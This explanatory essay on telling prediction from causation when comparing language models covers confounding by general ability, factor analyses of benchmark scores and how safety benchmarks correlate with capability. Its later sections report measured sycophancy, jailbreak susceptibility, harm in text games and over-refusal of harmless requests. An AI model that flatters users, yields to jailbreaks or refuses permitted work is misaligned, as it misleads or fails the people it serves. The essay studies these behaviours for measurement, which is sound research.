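# Prediction or cause? Behavioural traits, general ability and statistical controls in comparisons of AI models

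## Why might a trait that predicts success not cause it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, differ in what they can do and in how they tend to act. Some flatter their users more than others, take more risks, or share more with their partners in a game. Researchers now measure such tendencies across dozens of models at a time and often find that they correlate with success at a later task. The tendency may help a model succeed, or the models that have it may be better overall and would have succeeded anyway. Epidemiologists, economists and psychologists have worked on the same problem for about a century, and most of the tools for thinking about it come from their work.

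In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), the running example here, 41 models played six economic games and then worked in teams that shared a budget, analysed data and wrote scientific reports. The researchers scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. How a model played the games predicted the quality of its team's reports, and several of the more cooperative ways of playing were associated with better reports.

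A buyer choosing a model to run in teams of AI agents might use that result, as might a developer deciding whether to train his own model to cooperate more. Kumar and colleagues have both readers in mind, since they offer the games as a quick way to screen models and also raise the prospect of training models for collaborative behaviour. The buyer only needs cooperative models to tend to do well, whereas the developer needs his own model to do better if it becomes more cooperative. Cooperative models could tend to do well even if training a model to cooperate more would not improve its performance.

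Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with rain. Someone who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella needs a forecast. Someone who faces a drought and wonders about paying for a rain dance needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. They write the payoff of a decision as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is what the decision-maker chooses and Y is the outcome, here rain. The gain from changing X₀ then has two parts:

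dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is what the choice is worth at a given level of rain, and calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the choice on the rain, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast is enough. A rain dance is worth nothing unless it brings rain, so deciding whether to dance requires an estimate of ∂Y/∂X₀. A buyer can likewise rely on prediction, because choosing a model does not change how well it works, but a developer who changes a trait to improve a model needs to know whether the trait affects success.

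Confusing prediction with causation can do harm. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2019) point out in *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* that a past stay in hospital helps predict whether a heart patient will die, but this is no reason to stop admitting people to hospital.

### The vocabulary

A behavioural trait is a stable tendency of a model to act in a certain way, whereas a capability is something the model is able to do. Much of the technical literature calls traits "propensities", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes them from capabilities in the same way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The system is able to find the best allocation but keeps producing a worse one.

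They also point to a formal difference between capabilities and traits. More of a capability helps or at least does no harm, but either too much or too little of a trait can do harm. Suppose a model can choose between $10 for certain, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is the best choice. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, even if both can calculate the averages correctly.

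Trait and capability are distinct ideas, but the scores that researchers collect may not separate them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that many existing tests mix the two when the test situations vary in difficulty. For example, a model may look selfish in a game only because it misread the payoff rules.

General ability is whatever makes a model do well or badly across many benchmarks (standard tests). It is a latent variable, which means researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from several measured scores. The outcome is the later result that somebody cares about, such as the accuracy of a team's report.

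A standardised score is the number of standard deviations a measurement lies above or below the average, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. If models average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a model with 60 points has a standardised score of +1. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two measurements follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A regression coefficient is the slope of the best-fitting line, which is the expected difference in one quantity for each unit of difference in another. With one predictor and standardised scores on both sides, the slope equals the correlation (Pearl, 2013, *Linear Models*). With several predictors, each coefficient is the slope among cases that have the same values of the other predictors.

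A 95% credible interval is the range in which a Bayesian analysis places a quantity, such as a correlation, with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right. An interval for a correlation that lies wholly above zero is good evidence that the two variables tend to rise together, but it is not evidence of why they do.

### Three drawings

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and each causal claim as an arrow. An arrow from A to B means that if someone intervened to change A and left the other variables in the diagram alone, B would change. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) introduces these diagrams to psychologists in plain language. Three small diagrams are enough for the cooperation case.

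The trait may cause the outcome. Cooperation would improve report quality if, for example, agents that shared a budget sensibly left enough for the colleagues who write the report.

*Ability causes both.* In this case, general ability affects both cooperation and report quality, but neither of these affects the other. An abler model works out that high joint effort is rewarded in the game, and it also writes better code. Ability is then a confounder, a common cause that makes the two correlate. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (Adlakha and Kuo, 2023) uses the standard example that children with bigger feet read better because they are older.

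Both can also be true at once, with ability raising cooperation and quality while cooperation has some effect of its own on quality. Rohrer gives an example with education, income and intelligence, in which people with a college degree earn about $1,500 a week and people without one about $700. Intelligence may lead people both to finish college and to earn more, so the $800 difference mixes any effect of the degree with the effect of intelligence and can't be attributed to the degree alone.

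(A fourth drawing, with an arrow from report quality back to cooperation, is hard to credit when the models stay fixed between the two tests. Writing a report does not change how the same weights play a game next week.)

A correlation between trait and outcome cannot pick among these drawings. The reason is a rule that the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out in 1921 and that Pearl restates for modern readers. With standardised scores and straight-line effects, give every arrow a number for its strength. The correlation between two variables is then a sum over the routes that connect them, where each route contributes the product of the numbers along it. (Routes on which two arrowheads meet at the same variable do not count.) Call the direct effect of trait on outcome α, the effect of ability on outcome β, and the effect of ability on trait γ. The correlation between trait and outcome is

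α + βγ

A study that measures only trait and outcome supplies one number, the total. There are endless ways to split it.

### What 0.49 means to a forecaster and to a trainer

Suppose general ability correlates 0.7 with the trait and 0.7 with the outcome, and nothing else links the trait to the outcome. Models that score one standard deviation above average on the trait are then, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average in ability. Each standard deviation of ability adds 0.7 standard deviations to the expected outcome, so the expected outcome for these models is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 standard deviations above average. The trait and the outcome therefore correlate 0.49, even though the trait has no effect on the outcome.

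Other arrow strengths give exactly the same figure. The values below are invented, but each row is a possible world.

| Drawing | Ability → trait | Ability → outcome | Trait → outcome | Correlation of trait and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait causes outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ability causes both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Both at once, trait helps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 |
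| Both at once, trait harms | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.64 − 0.15 = 0.49 |

A forecaster can rely on the correlation of 0.49 in every row. If she picks two models at random and bets on the one with the higher trait score, she will choose the better performer about 66% of the time (assuming bell-shaped scores), compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is useful if the trait is much easier to measure than the outcome, but it is far from certain, since the trait accounts for only 0.49², or about 24%, of the variation in outcomes. In the case where ability causes both the trait and the outcome, a forecaster who could measure ability would gain nothing from the trait, because the trait's regression coefficient after controlling for ability is (0.49 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²), which is zero.

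The column that matters to someone who trains models is "Trait → outcome", which gives the effect of raising the trait by one standard deviation while leaving ability alone. Depending on the row, the outcome improves by 0.49, doesn't change, improves by 0.24, or gets worse by 0.15. The correlation is therefore a reason to try the experiment, but it doesn't justify expecting a gain of 0.49. Training the trait can also make it a worse predictor. In the world where ability causes both, a high trait score is informative only because able models tend to have one, so a model that got its score from special training will do worse than predicted. Adlakha and Kuo make the same point with a university that registers every student as a physics major because physics majors have better attitudes to experiments. The students' attitudes don't change, and being registered as a physics major no longer predicts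 them.

The same data on ten thousand more models would narrow the credible interval around 0.49 but would not rule out any of the four rows. Measuring the third variable helps a good deal, but the correlations alone still do not determine which way the arrows point. Adlakha and Kuo simulated three variables, A, B and C, with correlations of 0.50 between A and B, 0.20 between A and C, and 0.80 between B and C. They then fitted all six diagrams that join every pair with an arrow and contain no loops. All six reproduce the correlations, but raising A by one standard deviation changes C by 0.20 in two of them, by −0.27 in another, and not at all in the other three. Columbia Public Health's methods guide *Path Analysis* also warns that fitting a diagram to the data does not test its causal claims. Justifying one diagram over another requires an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism.

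### Why the problem is worse for AI models

Controlling for age is easy in the example of children and shoes, because there are plenty of seven-year-olds to compare with one another. Language models are harder to match. Studies of traits usually compare whole models, and two models from different developers differ in size, training data, architecture and later fine-tuning. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, catalogued 92 openly released models and wrote that existing models "intertwine a number of design decisions". Size and the amount of training text predicted benchmark scores well, but adding facts about the data and the architecture cut the prediction error by a further 3 to 28%, depending on the benchmark.

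Liu and colleagues found that some choices about training data were correlated with several scores at once. Models whose training text was more than about 20 to 25% computer code did better on a programming test and worse on tests of everyday language reasoning. Models that produced more web-like text, a sign of more web pages in training, did worse on TruthfulQA. That test measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so it comes close to measuring a trait. Liu and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and leave causal claims to experiments.

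The common cause of cooperation and report quality may be ability itself, or it may lie further back, with the developer. A well-funded, careful developer may train a larger model on cleaner text and also put more work into teaching it to cooperate with partners. Cooperation and report quality would then rise together even if ability had no effect on cooperation. "Ability" in the diagram therefore partly stands for everything the developer did to build the model. Model size has the clearest broad effect, since it raises many benchmark scores at once. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the dominant factor behind those scores appears to be a proxy for size. Other differences in how models are built are often secret or hard to describe. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared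 how models handle conditional statements and looked for broad design features that would explain why they differed so much. Whether a model was open or proprietary made no detectable difference, and the paper attributes the variation to "idiosyncratic and largely opaque combinations" of training data, internal representations and fine-tuning.

The cooperation study has this problem. Each model has one set of game scores, however many reports its teams write, so the scores can only explain differences between models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden capability could drive both the play and the reports. They therefore describe their result as a predictive association, meaning that knowing one quantity improves a forecast of the other. They do not claim causal identification, which would require a study design and assumptions that make it possible to infer from the data what happens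 when cooperation changes.

Researchers can control for some differences in how models are built by comparing models within one family, a line of models that a developer builds from shared data and methods. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematics problems across languages, groups its models by family and size so that architecture, pretraining data and tokenization stay fixed within a family while size varies. This design helps more with studying size than with studying cooperation, because general ability usually rises with size within a family too. A 32-billion-parameter model that cooperates more than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family is probably also more capable.

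## Is there one general ability behind most benchmark scores?

So far the causal diagrams have shown general ability as a single point, with one arrow to the trait and another to the outcome. Benchmark results give some reason to draw it that way. Models that do well at mathematics usually also do well at coding, science and general knowledge, even though the tests have little subject matter in common. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the question to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Spearman proposed a single underlying variable, "general intelligence" or g. Psychologists still disagree about whether g exists in the mind or only summarises test results, and AI researchers now have the same disagreement about models.

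### From a table of scores to a single number

The usual method starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Benchmarks differ in their averages and spreads, so the analyst first standardises every column. She then finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would always increase the spread. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and each model's value on it is the model's component score. The second component is the weighted sum with the largest spread among those uncorrelated with the first.

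Here is an invented example with five models and three benchmarks.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Standardised scores | Component score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 30 | −1.41, −0.71, 0 | −1.22 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 20 | −0.71, 0, −1.41 | −1.22 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 25 | 0, −1.41, −0.71 | −1.22 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 35 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 1.22 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 40 | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 2.45 |

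Every pair of benchmarks in this table has the same correlation, 0.7, so the three benchmarks get equal weights of 1/√3, or about 0.577. Model E's component score is 0.577 × (1.41 + 1.41 + 1.41) = 2.45. The variance of the five component scores (the square of their standard deviation) is 2.4. The three standardised columns each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, of the variance. Models A, B and C get the same component score, although A is weakest at knowledge, B at coding and C at maths.

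If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. A large share therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation and doesn't explain why the benchmarks correlate.

Factor analysis starts from the same table but assumes that each score has two parts, one from a shared latent variable (the factor) and one specific to that benchmark. A benchmark's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In the example, a single factor with a loading of about 0.84 on each benchmark reproduces all three correlations, because Wright's rule, with the factor as the common cause, gives 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. The factor accounts for 70% of the variance, and the other 30% is specific to individual benchmarks. Principal components gave 80% for the same data. Kearns points out that this method implicitly treats all variance as shared, including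 any that comes from the odd phrasing or answer format of one benchmark.

Item response models work with single questions. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that they treat a correct answer as a random event whose probability depends on ability, so that a hard question can count for more than an easy one. A common version is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

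where θ is the model's ability, β the question's difficulty, α how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones, and c the chance of guessing right. On a question with four options, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a close relative of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula behind it:

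score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the steepness of that benchmark's curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If the steepness is 1, a model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. Unlike an ordinary item response model, the formula uses the score on a whole benchmark instead of the answers to individual questions, which developers often don't publish.

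Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Principal component analysis needs a score for every pair, or estimates of the missing ones. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models were tested on both models' benchmarks.

The index assumes a single dimension, so being able to compute it is not evidence that one exists. Ho and colleagues write that this assumption "is of course not the case" and that they made it for simplicity. The evidence comes from how well the formula fits. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounts for 71% of the variation on average. A critical essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares the index to IQ and adds that the choice of S-curve determines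 the distances between models. The ranking of models is therefore safer to use than the size of the gaps.

### How much do the scores have in common?

Ryan Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The clearest single-factor result on current benchmarks is in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on the factor. The paper also uses parallel analysis to compare the factors in the real data with those that arise by chance in random data of the same size, and only one factor was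 stronger than chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks published since 2023 and estimates the missing scores.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Main factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell et al. (2023) | 29 | 34 tasks | Factor analysis | Largest of three factors: 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% of variance |
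| Epoch AI (2025) | Those with at least 8 scores | Published since 2023 | Principal components | About half of variance |
| Kearns (2025 thesis) | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues (2026) | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% of variance |
| Krakauer (2026) | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of variance |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares only of the variance the benchmarks have in common. They also depend a good deal on which models and tests are included. Still, the average correlation between benchmarks is clearly positive in every study that reports it, from 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data to 0.82 in Krakauer's. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical share of variance that g explains in people.

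Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The comprehension factor correlated 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. When factors correlate, an analyst can place a more general factor above them. Many psychologists describe human abilities this way, with g at the top and broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it. Whether a study reports one factor or three therefore depends partly on whether the analyst adds this higher level. Burnell and colleagues also had data on only 29 AI models, and according to Kearns, the fit of their factor model fell short of the usual standard in social science.

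Simple correlations show the same thing without a factor model. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter that scores bunch up near 0 or 100%. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a maths test predicts a model's rank on a coding test nearly as well as another coding test does. This is good evidence for something general, but it also makes it hard to show that a maths benchmark measures mathematical ability in particular.

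### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's second component gives high scores to models that do well at using a computer and completing office tasks, and low scores to models that do well at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It only just stood out from what random data would produce, but Ho and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Several Claude models did worse than the index predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These differences match the developers' known priorities, so they are unlikely to be pure noise.

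Krakauer argues that the general factor has been getting weaker. The analysis uses five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component accounts for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to developers beginning to specialise. But each period has only seven models, and the share could also fall if most new models score near the maximum on a test, because their scores then vary too little to correlate strongly with other scores. For models released after September 2024 the share is 64%, but that figure comes from four benchmarks and only four models. In every group large enough for a parallel analysis, the analysis supported only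 one factor.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the scores and finds that seven of the ten benchmark pairs then correlate negatively, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of it results from the subtraction itself. When the weights are nearly equal, as they are here, subtracting the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its own average on some tests has to be below it on others. If five benchmarks all correlated equally, with no clusters of related skills, the leftover correlations would be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The differences between pairs are better evidence about how skills are related. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80, so hard reasoning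 problems do seem to form a separate group.

Kearns's thesis tries to separate capabilities from the benchmark results that are supposed to measure them. It uses BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis of 19 of these tasks, one factor dominates, and scores on it rise with model size. Kearns then builds a different statistical model, in which an AI model's size affects several capabilities, the capabilities affect task scores along an S-curve, and each task has its own error. In this analysis, three sizeable factors replace the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, semantic intuition, and problems with many steps.

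Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but a comparison in the thesis weakens this conclusion. A statistical model with the S-curve but without size splits the variance in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so most of the split came from the curve rather than from the information about size. Size also accounts for only about 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor. When Kearns removes the part of each task's scores that size predicts, the average correlation between tasks falls only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size here means the number of parameters, so some of the remaining correlation may come from differences in the amount of training text.

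### Does the factor cause the scores?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is the first component of a set of tests, from psychological g, which would be a real capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Anyone with a table of positively correlated scores can calculate psychometric g. Psychological g is a hypothesis, and several other explanations would fit the same scores.

Benchmark scores can correlate simply because models improve over time. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other benchmark that covers a similar period, because models released so far apart rank the same way on nearly everything. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. If the figure were 60% for two benchmarks that had nothing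 else in common, each would correlate √0.6, or about 0.77, with release date, and they would correlate √0.6 × √0.6, or 0.6, with each other. That would be enough to produce a large first component. But the trend explains only part of the factor. When Krakauer removed it from all five benchmarks, they still correlated 0.71 on average, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

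Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is another candidate. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Model size alone explained about 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, and Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. More compute may well raise scores by giving a model some general capacity, but it could also produce the same benchmark table by improving many separate skills at once.

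Developers can also produce a general factor by practising for the tests. Krakauer notes that they train on overlapping collections of internet text and tune their models against known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call their factor general achievement rather than intelligence because they found little evidence that models can solve truly new problems. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but customers want them all. A rich developer in the contingent world would buy data for maths, coding and science, and its models would beat a poorer developer's in all three, even if training in one field didn't help in another. Epoch AI takes the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world,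 because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. If there were 100 unrelated small skills and each benchmark drew on 70 of them at random, any two benchmarks would share about 49 skills, or 70% of the skills each one uses. If all the skills counted equally, the scores would correlate about 0.7, the same as in the five-model example above. The first component would look just as strong as in that example, but it would reflect only the overlap between the tests.

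A test of something no developer had trained for could help to decide between these explanations. Epoch AI suggests finding one and checking whether its scores follow the general component, but adds that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close by giving ten models three tests from human neuropsychology. The combined score correlated 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, which favours a broad ability. One part, an image version of Raven's matrices (a puzzle in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes), correlated only 0.09. With ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result is only weak evidence against a broad ability.

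### What a confounding argument needs

The argument that ability might explain a link between cooperation and report quality only requires something that differs between models and affects both. This could be a single reasoning capacity, model size, the developer's resources or the release date. For example, newer models might cooperate more in games because developers have changed how they train them, and write better reports because they have seen more code. The two measures would then correlate even if Thomson was right and there was no general ability.

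The confounder is whatever produces the benchmark results, so the arrows in the diagram have to start there, not from the component score, which is calculated from those results. A developer who trained a model on leaked benchmark questions would raise its component score but leave its reports as bad as before.

A strong factor among ability tests is also not evidence that the factor affects a behavioural trait. None of these analyses included cooperation games, and a trait could vary widely between models without being related to their benchmark results. Researchers have to check for a relationship with each measure separately.

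The number of dimensions matters when a researcher uses one score to represent the whole confounder. Suppose that each standard deviation of skill at long computer tasks, the kind of skill Epoch AI's second component picks up, raises both cooperation and report quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This would add 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, to the correlation between them. Holding the first component constant would not remove any of this, because the two components are uncorrelated by construction. Such a skill is an obvious concern for teams of AI agents that analyse data and write code.

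## Which behavioural measures rise and fall with general ability?

General ability can only confound a trait that it is related to, and the strength of that relationship varies between behavioural tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first large set of measurements of this relationship in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many AI safety benchmarks mostly track general ability, so that a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing. Their measurements also help show whether a trait score predicts success only because more able models have more of the trait.

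### The capabilities correlation

Ren and colleagues first ran 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and general knowledge. They defined a model's capabilities score as its score on the first principal component of these results, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. Scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

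Ren and colleagues then tested the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scoring where necessary so that a higher number meant safer behaviour. For example, they replaced the share of attacks that succeed against a model with the share that fail. The capabilities correlation is the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the safety score across models. They write it as a percentage, so 78.7% means 0.787.

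| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Picks the truth over a common misconception | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | An AI judge likes the model's replies | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human users prefer the model's replies | 62.1% |
| IFEval | Obeys checkable instructions | 57.8% |
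| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| RuLES, red-team version | Keeps to a rule when a user tries to get around it | 16.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids biased guesses when the text doesn't settle the answer | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does little harm in text adventure games | −49.9% |
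| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely to track ability than tests of behaviour. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with ability, because plausible arguments had poorly predicted the correlations they found.

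The scoring formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 70%. For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same questions in place of the capabilities score. On MMLU, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, correlated 95.5% with accuracy. Another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score contains an extra term. If a model is right a share p of the time when its confidence is c, then

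Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so (p − c)² is zero for both. But p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better (lower) Brier score. Calibration error leaves out p(1 − p), but it can still correlate with ability. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9%.

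### How low is a low correlation?

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their ability benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation of that size ranks models much as another ability test would. Ren and colleagues don't derive the 40% figure from these comparisons, so it is best read as a convention.

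Ren and colleagues count MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% correlation with ability as low because a developer can't pass off a bigger model as a safer one if bigger models get worse safety scores. This convention suits their purpose better than it suits a study of prediction, where ability can be a confounder whether its correlation with a trait is positive or negative. In their data, sycophancy rises with ability, with a correlation of about 0.67. If ability also correlated 0.7 with success at some later task, more sycophantic models would tend to do better at that task, with a correlation of about 0.47 (0.67 × 0.7), even if sycophancy contributed nothing.

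A correlation with ability just under the threshold can still distort results. At 0.4, ability would still produce a correlation of 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28, between the trait and the outcome. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. The bias benchmarks in the table may well be less correlated with ability than MT-Bench is, but these data don't show that studies of them can ignore ability.

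### Does a high correlation mean that a test measures only ability?

A benchmark can correlate highly with general ability without measuring it, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading scores because both rise with age. Ren and colleagues are therefore wrong to infer from a high correlation that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". A correlation of 0.787 also leaves about 38% of the variation in MT-Bench rankings unexplained, and some of that could be a real difference in behaviour. They do accept that a benchmark may capture a real safety property even though scores on it rise with ability. In that case, they advise working on other problems, since larger models will probably improve on this one anyway.

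What a model has to do to score well on a benchmark helps show whether the score will rise with general ability. On MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the score depends on how much judges like the replies. Judges tend to like correct replies, so these benchmarks partly measure ability. The link to ability is less obvious for TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues repeat a distinction between truthfulness, which is whether a statement matches the world, and honesty, which is whether it matches what the speaker believes. A model that has learned a popular myth and repeats it is honest but not truthful. TruthfulQA gives it the same mark as a model that has the right information but states the myth anyway. More knowledge therefore raises the score even if honesty stays the same. A test of honesty would have to establish what a model believes before checking whether it says something else.

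Two versions of one benchmark can have very different correlations with general capability. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, the share of true answers has a capabilities correlation of 32.8%. A model can do well on this measure by replying that it has no comment. If the score also requires answers to be informative, the correlation rises to 72.9%. On BBQ, the test of social bias, the correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions. It is 76.8% for the questions that the text gives enough information to answer, probably because careful reading is enough to get them right.

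A benchmark's capabilities correlation also depends on the type of model tested. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not been through the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated −79.2% with ability among base models, but only −31.4% among chat models. For IFEval, the correlation was 16.6% among base models and 57.8% among chat models. Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the correlations may be different for models trained with later methods.

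### Safety scores in newer models

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested a larger and more recent group. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, used item response theory to estimate each model's standing on each benchmark, and did a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. If the safety scores mostly reflected general ability, one factor should have dominated, as it does in ability benchmarks. Three factors explained 77%, though the researchers consider only the finding of at least two factors robust.

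The three factors are labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and correlates at between −0.67 and −0.77 with those two. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation across all eight benchmarks is only 0.10, compared with 0.675 among Ren and colleagues' ability benchmarks.

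Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report how their factors correlate with general ability, but they found a correlation of only 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness. If truthfulness still follows ability as closely as multiple-choice TruthfulQA did in 2024, refusal strictness can't also follow ability closely, unless some other influence cancels the correlation this would create between the two traits. A single average safety score would hide this difference, because it would combine a trait that may depend heavily on ability with one that may hardly depend on it.

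### Cooperation and the developer

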